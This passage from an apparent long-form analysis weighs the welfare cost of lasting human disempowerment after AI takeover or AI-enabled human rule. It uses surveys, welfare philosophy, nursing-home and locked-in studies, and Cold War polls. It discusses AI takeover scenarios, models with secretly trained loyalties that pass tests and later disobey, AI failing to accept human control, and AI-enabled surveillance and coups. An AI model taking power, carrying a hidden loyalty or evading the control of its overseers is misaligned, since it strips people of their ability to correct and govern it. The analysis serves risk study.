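People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend.

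If AI did the work of employees and managers better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on humans would lose out to those that did not. Wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make things for people who could no longer pay.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and rulers who treat them too badly risk a revolt. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for its police and army would have much less to fear from a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that get most of their revenue from oil, which depend less on their citizens and can become less answerable to them.

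An obvious remedy, taxing the AI economy to pay everyone an income, would make people depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer needs them, because people who live on state payments have little to bargain with. Culture could also become more harmful to people. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading such ideas however much harm they did.

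People as a whole could lose their influence even if no AI were misaligned and every system did exactly what its owner asked. In Bostrom's model, that would count as a successful launch, and research on making AI systems obey would do little to prevent this loss of influence.

The paper describes two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or become richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little real influence over government. In absolute disempowerment, which could follow, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

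Critics have questioned whether this is inevitable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people who own capital would still have a large income after wages disappeared, although they would be a small minority. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the pressures that make things worse but omit the resistance that might stop them, since people would notice what was happening, organise and fight over it.

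Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that AI could help governments predict and shut down unrest. That answer is stronger for the later stages than for the beginning, when employers still need workers and votes still count. Jedlička's alternative might not be peaceful either, because he expects that AI could bring major social conflict, which might itself kill many people.

### How long survivors would live

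Estimates of deaths do not specify how long the survivors would live. Greenblatt gave some rough odds beneath Soares's essay, and did not count it as killing if AI systems let everyone live a normal lifespan but provided no life extension and let civilisation end after that. In his 2025 notes, he counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to everyone's death within 300 years, so someone alive today could die of old age in a future that he classes as extinction.

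The lifespans below are inferences from what each scenario assumes.

| Scenario | How long survivors live | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems care about what people want, as in Nesov's default | Perhaps centuries or more | Advanced medicine costs a superintelligence very little |
| AI systems avoid killing people but do nothing else for them | An ordinary lifespan at best | Food and shelter do not cure ageing |
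| AI systems fight people or each other | Often less than an ordinary lifespan | War destroys farms, hospitals and power supplies |
| AI systems keep only scans of people's brains | No time at all if nobody runs the scans, possibly very long if somebody does | Many people would not accept that a digital copy is them |
| Relative disempowerment | An ordinary lifespan or much longer | Medicine improves, but people need money or public support to get it |
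| Absolute disempowerment | Less than an ordinary lifespan | People cannot afford necessities |

These differences can reverse the result of a calculation. If a takeover killed half of humanity, as Greenblatt expects, the survivors would have to live another 80 years on average to make up for the years the dead lost. They would easily exceed that if they lived for centuries, but would fall well short with ordinary lifespans.

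Gradual disempowerment would also affect older and younger people differently. If relative disempowerment lasted several decades before things got worse, many older people would benefit from better medicine and die before the later stage. Today's children, and anyone whose life the new medicine had extended, might live through both stages.

### Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment

A calculation also needs the probability of each outcome, but the best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction and disempowerment. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) gave each participant one of three similar questions. The first was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second limited this to the next 100 years, and the third to cases where people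 cannot control advanced AI. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability above 10 per cent.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent to the first question. For that study, the audience of an event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question, and their average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and their answers are ambiguous in the same way.

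Readers can easily mistake these answers for estimates of extinction alone. Even Grace and colleagues report them under a heading that mentions only extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, gives researchers' average estimate of "extinction risk" within 100 years as 14.4 per cent, but the survey's 100-year question also covered disempowerment. The review also lists well-known people's estimates, from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

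An answer can change greatly with the definition used. Someone who shared Nesov's odds would say 20 per cent if the question were only about extinction. If it also covered "severe" disempowerment, they could say anything from 20 to 98 per cent, depending on whether they counted a comfortable life without power as severe.

Even a low answer is hard to use. Suppose a researcher gives the median answer of 5 per cent, is thinking only of takeovers, and agrees with Greenblatt about their outcomes. The chance of extinction would then be about 1.25 per cent. The average person would have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in a takeover and a 2.5 per cent chance of surviving one under the control of misaligned AI. A calculation should therefore count only half of the 5 per cent as a risk of death.

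## What lasting loss of control costs the person who lives with it

Suppose that misaligned AI takes over the world but spares everyone and looks after them well. Someone alive today might then live for centuries in good health, with friends, a pleasant home and plenty to do, but never again have any influence over who runs the world or how. A calculation that includes this outcome needs a quality weight for a year of such a life.

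Standard health questionnaires would give this life a weight close to 1, as they would the life of a healthy, calm prisoner. The EQ-5D, for example, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*), but has no question about power or freedom.

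How precise the weight needs to be depends on how much people care about the distant future. If such a life lasted 1,400 years and every year counted equally, it would be worth more than 40 years of life as it is now at any weight above about 0.03 (40/1,400). A discount rate of 3 per cent reduces the 1,400 years to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the weight would have to be above roughly 0.56. The difference between a weight of 0.9 and one of 0.5 therefore hardly matters to someone who does not discount and whose alternative is never launching, but it could change the answer for someone who does discount.

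### Three kinds of control

People can lose control over daily matters such as where they live, what work they do and when they go to bed. They can lose collective self-government, the ability to join with others to choose rulers, change laws and remove a government that treats them badly. Humanity could also lose the power to decide what happens on Earth and beyond.

A person can lose any one of these without losing the others. When Britain ruled Hong Kong, residents had a good deal of freedom in business and private life, but London appointed their governor. A nursing home resident in a democracy may be able to vote but have no choice about what to eat for breakfast. Nobody has yet experienced the loss of humanity's standing, since even conquered peoples lost their power to other humans.

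Losing control over daily life does the most obvious harm, because it can leave people stuck with work, places and company they dislike. But comfortable disempowerment need not involve this loss. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov points out that physics governs every atom in our bodies without forcing our decisions. He thinks a superintelligence could likewise shape the world and still leave people's choices to them. It could even leave some problems unsolved to give people challenges of their own.

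The loss of self-government is harder to value. Each person has only a tiny share of it to lose, since a single vote almost never decides a national election. They mainly lose protection, because the rulers no longer have to treat them well. Over a very long life, that protection could be very valuable. Suppose AI systems look after everyone, but each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they stop and everyone dies. A life expectancy of 1,400 years then falls to about 580, or to about 93 if the chance is 1 per cent a year. Each year is as pleasant as before, and people might not know about the danger, but they could do nothing to reduce it.

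Nesov is more optimistic. He argues that if AI systems are competent enough to stop their own values from drifting, even a slight concern for humanity would last indefinitely. He may be right, but the people who depended on that concern would have no way to make sure it lasted.

According to Nesov, a lasting loss of control would leave each person less room to grow. With only a sliver of the available matter, nobody could ever become as capable as the AI systems in charge, and people would run out of resources sooner in the very distant future. He thinks four billion galaxies are within reach, or half a galaxy for each person now alive. That is a vast amount of property to lose, but a person would probably miss little of it in their first thousand years. The loss is more serious for people who hope to become much more than human, or who care a lot about what humanity achieves.

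Some of these losses might also follow a successful launch. Nesov assumes that if humanity survives, superintelligence will govern it, whether AI took over or people solved the alignment problem completely. If so, the catastrophe should be blamed only for the harm of being unable to change the arrangement if people come to dislike it, not for all the harm of living under superintelligent government.

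### What three theories of welfare imply

Philosophers often divide theories of what makes a life go well into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some count only pleasure and pain, some count whether people get what they want, and some list several things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

If only pleasure and pain matter, a powerless life is as good as a free one that feels the same. Its weight is 1, or more if AI makes life more enjoyable than it is today. Loss of control lowers the weight only if it makes people feel worse, perhaps through humiliation, boredom or fear of what the AI might do next.

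These feelings could fade. If people rated their lives at 0.7 for the first 50 years after a takeover and at 1 from then on, the average weight over an expected 1,400 years would be about 0.99. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it would be only about 0.76, because the unhappy years come first and count the most.

A well-known objection to this theory is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He argued that most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. Comfortable disempowerment is much less extreme, since people's friendships and hobbies would be real, but their politics might not be. If a town council's decisions stood only when the AI happened to agree with them, its members would be a little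 like people in the machine, because they could feel as if they were governing without really doing so.

If what matters is getting what you want, the harm of losing control varies from person to person. Someone who has never voted and mainly wants time with their grandchildren might lose almost nothing, while a campaigner, or a scientist who hopes to be first to a discovery, might lose a lot. Health economists could quantify this harm with a method called the time trade-off. Someone who is indifferent between 100 comfortable years without a say and 70 otherwise similar years with one gives the powerless life a weight of 0.7. A person who sincerely prefers death to subjection gives it a weight of 0 or less.

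People's wants also change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they cannot have. If powerless people stopped wanting power, then on a simple version of the preference theory, they would have lost nothing. Many philosophers therefore count only the wants that people would have if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. This restriction would matter a great deal under AI systems that could influence what everyone reads and hears.

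Under the third kind of theory, losing control is bad in itself if autonomy is on the list. Suppose the list is pleasure, friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy, all equally important, and each of the three kinds of control makes up a third of autonomy. A person who keeps control over daily life but loses the other two kinds loses two thirds of one fifth of a good life, which leaves a weight of about 0.87. If autonomy made up half of a good life instead of a fifth, the weight would be 0.67. It would also be 0.67 on the original list if the person lost achievement too, because AI did everything worth achieving.

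Nobody knows how much autonomy and other goods each contribute to the value of a life, and some philosophers would refuse to add them up, since autonomy may be part of what makes the others valuable. Still, only someone with an unusual view would give a weight near zero to a life that is otherwise healthy, sociable and pleasant. Treating comfortable disempowerment as equivalent to death would therefore greatly overstate most people's loss.

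### Wishes about the wider world

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper that people have wishes QALYs do not capture. For instance, they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. They may also want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. His paper discusses concern for one's children, which favours a later launch, but people also want their parents to have happy lives, which favours an earlier one. The wish that the world should not end belonged to the analysis he had left for later. He thought AI could do a lot to help people understand things, by explaining them better and perhaps by improving people's minds. He added that most people already treat most devices, and to some extent their institutions, as black boxes, and that even highly educated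 people lack a theory of quantum gravity.

Bostrom is right that people live happily with things they don't understand, such as phones. But some people do understand phones, and anyone who distrusts one engineer's explanation can ask another. After a takeover, the explanations would come from the AI systems in charge, and perhaps no human could check them. Even a good explanation would not give people a say in how they were governed.

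A calculation could include some of Kulveit's examples by lowering the quality weight. If living in a baffling world makes each year worse, those years can count for less. The wish that the world should not end is harder to include, because it is partly about what happens after the person dies, when they have no years left to weight. A preference theory might still count the frustration of that wish as a loss to them, but a sum of quality-weighted years would leave it out.

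### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit considers powerlessness objectionable even when nothing unpleasant comes of it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, without having to answer to them, even if it never does so. A slave with a kind master may go years without an order or a blow, but still depends on the master's goodwill, and Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree the whole time.

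Pettit's later book *Just Freedom* (2014) uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law and customs of the time allow him to stop her. Pettit thinks free people should be able to look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Nora cannot do that.

A superintelligence that looked after powerless people would control them more completely than any master in history controlled slaves. Slaves sometimes escaped or rebelled, and their masters needed their work and eventually died. None of this would help people against a system that was far more capable than them, did not need them and did not age.

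One reply is that people already live under forces they do not control, including the weather, disease, world markets and the accident of where they were born. Nesov's comparison with physics suggests something similar. Pettit answers that obstacles are different from masters. A landslide that blocks the road limits where I can go, but it doesn't put me under anyone's command. A guard who could close the road whenever he liked would have me under his command, even if he always let me through. Unlike physics, an AI system with aims of its own could change how it treats us. Nesov's comparison is a good reason to think that people could still make real decisions in a world arranged by a superintelligence, but it does not show that they would be free in Pettit's sense.

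Pettit's account applies less clearly if people gradually lose their influence to thousands of competing companies and AI systems with nobody in charge. People could have as little say in such an economy as they would under a master, without any single party having power over them.

A stronger version of the reply is that billions of people have governments that already ignore them, so they have less self-government to lose, and a takeover might harm them less than it would harm a Norwegian. They would still lose the prospect of gaining self-government, which has some value because human regimes do fall.

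Other philosophers, including Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, reply that our freedom is limited by the probability that others will interfere with us, not by their mere ability to do so. Any large enough group of neighbours could overpower you, but that doesn't make you their slave. If Kramer and Carter are right, a master who is certain to stay kind takes away very little freedom, and the main worry is the chance each year that the master stops being kind.

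It is also unclear whether domination belongs in a quality weight. Someone who secretly reads your diary and puts it back has wronged you, but may not have made your life worse. If domination is a wrong of this sort, the weight for comfortable disempowerment could stay close to 1, and the objection would be to letting expected QALYs alone decide how fast to develop AI. People who think domination also makes a life worse would lower the weight, much as they would for lost autonomy.

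### Freedom and life satisfaction across countries

Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, examined how the answers to these two questions are related, using 2,365 yearly national averages from 155 countries between 2005 and 2025. They allowed for differences in income, health, social support, generosity and corruption.

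They estimate that a country where everyone was satisfied with their freedom would score 1.55 points higher than an otherwise similar country where nobody was. The difference fell to 0.73 points when they also accounted for people's emotions on the previous day. They infer that much of the benefit of freedom comes through enjoyment, laughter and doing interesting things. Having someone to count on was associated with a larger difference of 2.82 points.

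Converting a loss of 1.55 points into a quality weight requires a further assumption, because the scale doesn't specify which score represents a life no better than being dead. In a country that averages 6, the weight would be about 0.74 if such a life scores 0, and about 0.61 if it scores 2.

These weights are probably too low. Hardly any country is close to having nobody satisfied with their freedom, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. The causation may also run both ways, since people who are happy for other reasons may feel freer. Helliwell and colleagues checked one possible source of bias by splitting each country's respondents into random halves and using one half's answers about freedom and similar matters to explain the other half's life ratings. The estimates fell by less than 6 per cent, so the result is unlikely to come from cheerful individuals who give high answers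 to everything. But the check cannot rule out that people in happier countries feel freer because they are happier.

A more basic problem is that the question is about personal freedom, not self-government. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports that a median of 82 per cent of adults across 138 countries were satisfied with this freedom in 2025, up from 71 per cent two decades earlier. Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties declined steadily over the same period. More than 90 per cent of people said they were satisfied in Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which all score very low on political freedom. Only 48 per cent did in Greece, which scores well.

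Gallup found that satisfaction with freedom is closely related to how people feel about their household finances, which may help explain the Greek result. If people were rich but powerless, most might therefore say they were satisfied with their freedom, and they might also rate their lives highly. In Helliwell and colleagues' rankings for 2023 to 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States have the same average life rating, 6.82.

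This is the most direct evidence that people can live without much political power and still be satisfied. But some people in restrictive countries may feel pressure to answer positively, as Gallup acknowledges. Many residents of the Emirates are also migrants who chose to go there and can leave. In a world run by AI, there would be no freer country to move to or hope to imitate.

### Choice in nursing homes

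Comparisons between countries cannot show what happens when someone gives people more control or takes it away. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tried to find out in a Connecticut nursing home, where they suspected that residents were declining partly because they had almost no decisions to make. They published the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

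According to the World Database of Happiness entry on the study, the researchers picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each a different treatment. On the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they could make more of their own choices and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff watered the plants. Afterwards, the fourth-floor group had improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being.

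The study became famous mainly for a follow-up 18 months later, which reported that fewer of the residents with more responsibility had died. As Mike Hall explains in *Hotels and houseplants*, the researchers later corrected the test statistic for the difference in deaths from 3.14 to 1.73. If choice had no effect, chance alone would produce a statistic of at least 3.14 about 0.2 per cent of the time, and one of at least 1.73 about 8 per cent of the time. In their correction, the researchers called the result "only marginally significant". The psychologist James Coyne found that other researchers had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in the trade publication McKnight's.

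A study of 91 people could easily miss a real effect, so Hall goes too far in concluding that responsibility had no true effect on deaths. His criticism of the design is more serious, and it applies to the well-being results too. The researchers assigned people by floor, so any other difference between the floors, such as kinder staff or more sunlight, could have produced the improvement. The well-being results also come from only 45 people, about half of those eligible.

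Even if the results are right, they concern only control over daily life. The administrator granted the choices and could have withdrawn them, so the residents on the fourth floor still had a kind master in Pettit's sense. If they did become happier, that suggests small choices can improve people's lives without any change in who holds power, which is fairly good news about comfortable disempowerment.

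More than half of the 41 studies reviewed in *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents* found that doing things for themselves and having a say were essential to residents. They wanted to decide when to get up, what to wear and who shared their room, and to take part in far-reaching decisions. On a preference theory of well-being, these wishes count even if satisfying them would not make anyone more cheerful.

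### How people adapt to locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome have lost about as much control over their bodies as anyone can while remaining conscious. The syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, leaves them unable to speak or move their limbs. In the classic form, they can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down, although some later recover a little speech or movement.

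*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) is based on questionnaires sent to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to include. These 65 rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period they had known, to +5, the best period before their illness. Forty-seven, or 72 per cent, gave a rating of 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Only 21 per cent of the 65 spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

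The true proportion of contented patients could be much lower than 72 per cent, because very unhappy people may not have replied and most patients needed a carer's help to answer. If everyone missing from the results was unhappy, the proportion would be 28 per cent. Patients who had lived with the condition longer were happier, which may show that people adapt, but Bruno and colleagues note that unhappy patients may die sooner.

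In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) surveyed members of the same association in 2007 and surveyed them again in 2013. Of the 30 people who rated their lives both times, 11 gave a higher rating the second time, 10 gave the same rating and 9 gave a lower one. Only two of the 67 original participants had died, but 26 others did not return the second questionnaire. Patients who relied on a yes-no code to communicate had a median rating of +2, compared with +3 for the rest, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for suicidal thoughts.

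Yoshiki and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of the condition and found that patients tend to rate their psychological quality of life higher than their carers do. But between 27 and 68 per cent of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia in the studies that recorded this.

Only half of the contented patients in the survey by Bruno and colleagues wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, so a person can rate their life as good and still not want it prolonged. QALYs do not allow for this, because they multiply the quality of a life by its length. If people in comfortable captivity felt the same way, 1,400 years of it would be worth much less to them than 1,400 times the value of one year.

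These patients still have many of the protections that a takeover would remove. They can vote and refuse treatment, and their doctors answer to courts and families. People under a benevolent AI would be healthy but have none of these protections. The surveys therefore show that many people can adapt to an extreme loss of control over daily life, but not whether they would adapt as well to permanent subjection.

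Bruno and colleagues point out that healthy people often assume a locked-in life is not worth living, and they question quality weights that come from panels of healthy people. People who imagine a powerless future from the outside could make the same mistake and give it too low a weight. But nobody had engineered the contentment of the locked-in patients who rated their own lives. An AI system that controlled people's information, or could alter their brains, might be able to produce high ratings whatever their lives were like, so ratings from people under its control would be weaker evidence.

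## Permanent rule by people who command AI

Most people could lose control permanently even if AI never disobeyed anyone. If a handful of people owned a superintelligence that did whatever they told it, they could rule everyone else for as long as they liked.

### How a small group could take power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs a lot of help. In August 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and several allies tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

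Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could do the work of these helpers, and would not refuse. They describe three ways for a small group to use it:

- A political leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Insiders at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then rely on.
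- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, to develop weapons and to break into computers.

A plot could combine these. An executive could secretly train a model to obey them, and the army could then buy it to control its drones. The drones might pass every test and follow lawful orders for years, until the executive told them to disobey.

The plotters would also be taking a large risk. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that they would have to trust AI systems to help them seize power, with few people available to keep the systems in check. Misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. An attempted coup therefore makes takeover by people and takeover by AI both more likely, and a calculation that treats the two risks as unrelated would leave this out.

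### Why their rule could last

Totalitarian governments try to control almost every part of life, and none has yet lasted a century. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), called their short lifespan the best thing one can say about them. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to relatively normal lives.

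*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the end of totalitarian regimes to resistance at home, pressure from outside, and changes in values over time. AI could weaken all three.

Resistance at home works mainly because rulers need people. In 1980, striking Polish shipyard workers forced a communist government to accept an independent trade union, because the government could not run the shipyards without them. If AI ran the shipyards, workers could not shut them down by striking. Human police may also hesitate when a crowd is too large to confront without bloodshed, but AI police would not hesitate unless someone had trained them to.

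Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and they still could not follow most conversations. AI could follow every conversation. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day speaks nearly six million a year. At 20 cents per million words, a model could read a transcript of them all for a little over a dollar. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, but people already carry microphones in their phones.

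The Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died. The medicine that makes launching AI attractive in Bostrom's model would also keep rulers alive. At the death rate in that model, a ruler whom nobody removed would have an even chance of staying in power for about 970 years. Rulers could also leave instructions for AI systems to enforce after their death.

A group that ruled the whole world would face no outside pressure, since no foreign army would be left to defeat it. On Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his own estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also warned that people who want a world government to deal with global dangers could end up creating a totalitarian one.

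Caplan admits his estimate is a guess, and it predates modern AI. Spread evenly, the risk is about half a percentage point per century, which would be minor for people alive today, but a launch could concentrate much of it into a few years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons among the technologies that might soon make a totalitarian regime stable, but rates this outcome less likely than some other global catastrophes.

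Any regime might eventually end. Members of a ruling group, each with their own AI, could turn on each other. A ruler might lose interest after two centuries, or become kinder. If the chance of something like this is even 1 per cent a year, the regime will last about a hundred years on average.

How long the rule lasts matters greatly to people who live 1,400 years on average. The figures below assume that the rulers share their medicine and that the regime has the same chance of ending each year.

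| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Average time a person lives under it | Share of remaining life | Share when future years are discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 years | 3% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 580 years | 42% | 97% |
| None | 1,400 years | 100% | 100% |

Someone who counts every year equally should therefore worry much more about permanent tyranny than about a 50-year one. For someone who discounts later years, even 50 years of tyranny would cover most of the value they expect from their future. And if the rulers kept the medicine for themselves, many of their subjects would die before the regime fell.

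### What rulers would want from everyone else

In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, the user cousin_it objected that the paper compares only three futures: people live and die as they do now, AI gives everyone a long life, or AI kills everyone. In cousin_it's view, many near misses at alignment would lead to a fourth, such as inescapable servitude, that is much worse than death. One such near miss is powerful people aligning AI with themselves, which cousin_it thinks is becoming more likely by the day.

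Someone replied that servitude would no longer have an economic purpose. Plantation owners enslaved people to produce sugar and cotton, but rulers whose machines did every job better would gain nothing from forced labour. Rulers might still harm people if they enjoyed cruelty or wanted to use the matter in poor people's bodies for something else, but the history of slavery would be a weaker guide to what they would do. On this view, a lot depends on whether powerful people actively want to harm others or are mostly selfish and would help if it cost them very little or brought them public recognition.

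According to cousin_it, economics was irrelevant because powerful people want to feel dominant. Kings made their subjects call them "Your Majesty", though this produced nothing useful. A robot may serve dinner as well as a waiter, but it may not satisfy someone who enjoys having another person wait on them.

Another participant imagined the head of an AI company as god-emperor of a world of luxury and eternal life in which everyone had been brainwashed into gratitude. The participant thought this would not be ideal, but arguably much better than today's world of death and suffering. Pressed for something darker, cousin_it suggested that rulers might make people act out wars, breed them selectively, sell them to one another, or alter their minds so that they loved to serve. cousin_it offered these as possibilities, not a forecast, but claimed that absolute power over other people is bound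 to turn dark.

The hopeful side of this exchange argues, as people do about misaligned AI, that a trace of kindness might be enough if looking after everyone took only a billionth of a ruler's wealth. But cruelty would take just as little. In an earlier discussion, someone suggested to cousin_it that altruistic rulers would set up reserves where powerless people could live happily. cousin_it answered that human nature contains other urges too, and asked why most people would end up in the reserves and not with a less pleasant ruler, but got no reply.

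So a hopeful view has to assume that rulers have some goodwill and no stronger wish that conflicts with it, not just that they are mostly selfish. A ruler with no feelings about other people might let them starve, or clear them off land they occupied.

The bleak view, that servitude would be the normal condition, also depends on rulers wanting power over the daily lives of most of humanity, or wanting everyone else to be visibly worse off than they are. A ruler who wants to dominate people might be content with a court. If a thousand rulers each kept 10,000 attendants, that would be ten million people, or one in 800 of those now alive.

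There is historical evidence for both. Kulveit and colleagues compared a government that relies on AI to one that relies on oil revenue and needs little from its citizens. Some oil-funded governments, such as Qatar's, look after their citizens very well. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's family has grown rich from oil while much of the population has stayed poor. But ending poverty costs an oil state far more than a billionth of its income, so Equatorial Guinea is weak evidence of what its rulers would do if they could end poverty almost for free.

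The fall in Soviet killing after Stalin's death is more worrying. The same party still had to prevent a revolt but killed far fewer people, which suggests that much of the terror came from Stalin himself and not from what the party had to do to stay in power. His successors may also have needed less terror because people were already afraid. If much of the terror did come from Stalin, making a ruler perfectly secure would remove one motive for cruelty but would not change the ruler's character, which could decide how billions of people live.

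### Human rulers compared with misaligned AI

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson, one of the three who wrote about coups, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Davidson first compares typical humans with typical AI systems. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch their behaviour much more closely. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

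But a typical person would not seize the world, and perhaps a typical AI system would not either, so the comparison has to be between the people and AI systems that would. If an AI system takes over, its training has clearly gone wrong. Davidson thinks the training may have failed mainly to teach the system to accept human control, in which case the system could still have decent values otherwise. He also accepts that nobody knows much about what future systems will value, so the bad cases could be very bad.

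The people most willing to seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson considers less likely in AI. But many people behave badly to get ahead, and someone who already ruled the world would have less reason to do so.

Davidson raises an objection to his own view. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, where the systems are rewarded for getting things done. This could produce systems that are driven and efficient but care little about people.

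Much of Davidson's comparison is about how well each kind of ruler would use the resources of the universe. People alive today have a narrower interest in whether they would survive and how they would be treated. Human rulers have a clear advantage here because they need air, food and a habitable planet, so they are unlikely to allow the runaway industrial growth that causes many of the deaths in Ryan Greenblatt's estimate. Most would also have friends and relatives they wanted to keep alive.

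A example with mostly invented numbers illustrates how an AI takeover could compare with permanent human rule. Suppose the takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt expects, and the other half live comfortably without power at a quality weight of 0.9. Under human rulers, 10 per cent of people die, 80 per cent live at a weight of 0.7, and 10 per cent live in misery. Survivors in both cases live equally long.

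- AI takeover: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on average.
- Human takeover, with misery at −1: (0.8 × 0.7) − (0.1 × 1) = 0.46.
- Human takeover, with misery at −3: (0.8 × 0.7) − (0.1 × 3) = 0.26.

The two takeovers are almost equally bad at −1, although human rulers kill far fewer people, and the human takeover is clearly worse at −3. Someone who agrees with Davidson about sadism could still prefer human rulers if they thought few people would suffer from it or the suffering would be less extreme.

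### Red or dead

During the Cold War, pollsters asked people to choose between subjection and death, or between similar alternatives. The slogans of the time were "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". Bertrand Russell wrote in 1958 that communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction if those were the only alternatives left.

British and American answers were very different. During the Berlin crisis (1958 to 1961), Gallup asked people in Britain, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" According to Time, 31 per cent chose Red, 21 per cent chose nuclear war, and 48 per cent refused to answer. Among those who answered, about 60 per cent preferred communism. In the United States, a poll during the crisis of 1961 found that 82 per cent preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit about civil defence. The exhibit gives neither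 the pollster nor the wording, so the two results may not be comparable.

The wording certainly affected the answers. Time itself called the British question "loaded". Only one person in eight told the same pollsters that Berlin was worth a nuclear war, a smaller share than chose war over their own subjugation.

People could also survive a nuclear war, so an American who chose war may have been choosing a fair chance of survival and freedom. Gizmodo reports that most Americans in the 1960s believed the country could rebuild afterwards, though fewer wanted to go on living if their friends and neighbours were dead. In Britain, however, only 3 per cent thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out war.

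In principle, this choice puts an upper limit on the quality weight. Suppose a woman expects a 50 per cent chance of surviving a war, with a life as good as before if she does. If she still prefers war, she must value life under communism less than half as much as a free life, though she may still think it better than death. If she thought her chance of survival was only 5 per cent, the same choice would put the weight below 0.05.

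But people may not have been thinking about their own welfare at all. Some may have answered out of patriotism, and others because they thought the Soviet Union was less likely to attack a country whose citizens said they would fight. In an essay on nuclear deterrence, the philosopher McMahan (1986) noted that "red or dead" might express only a personal view on whether life under Soviet domination would be worth living, which he considered an absurdly narrow basis for deciding policy by its consequences. A calculation that counts only QALYs of people now alive needs exactly this judgement from each of them, and the polls did not isolate it.

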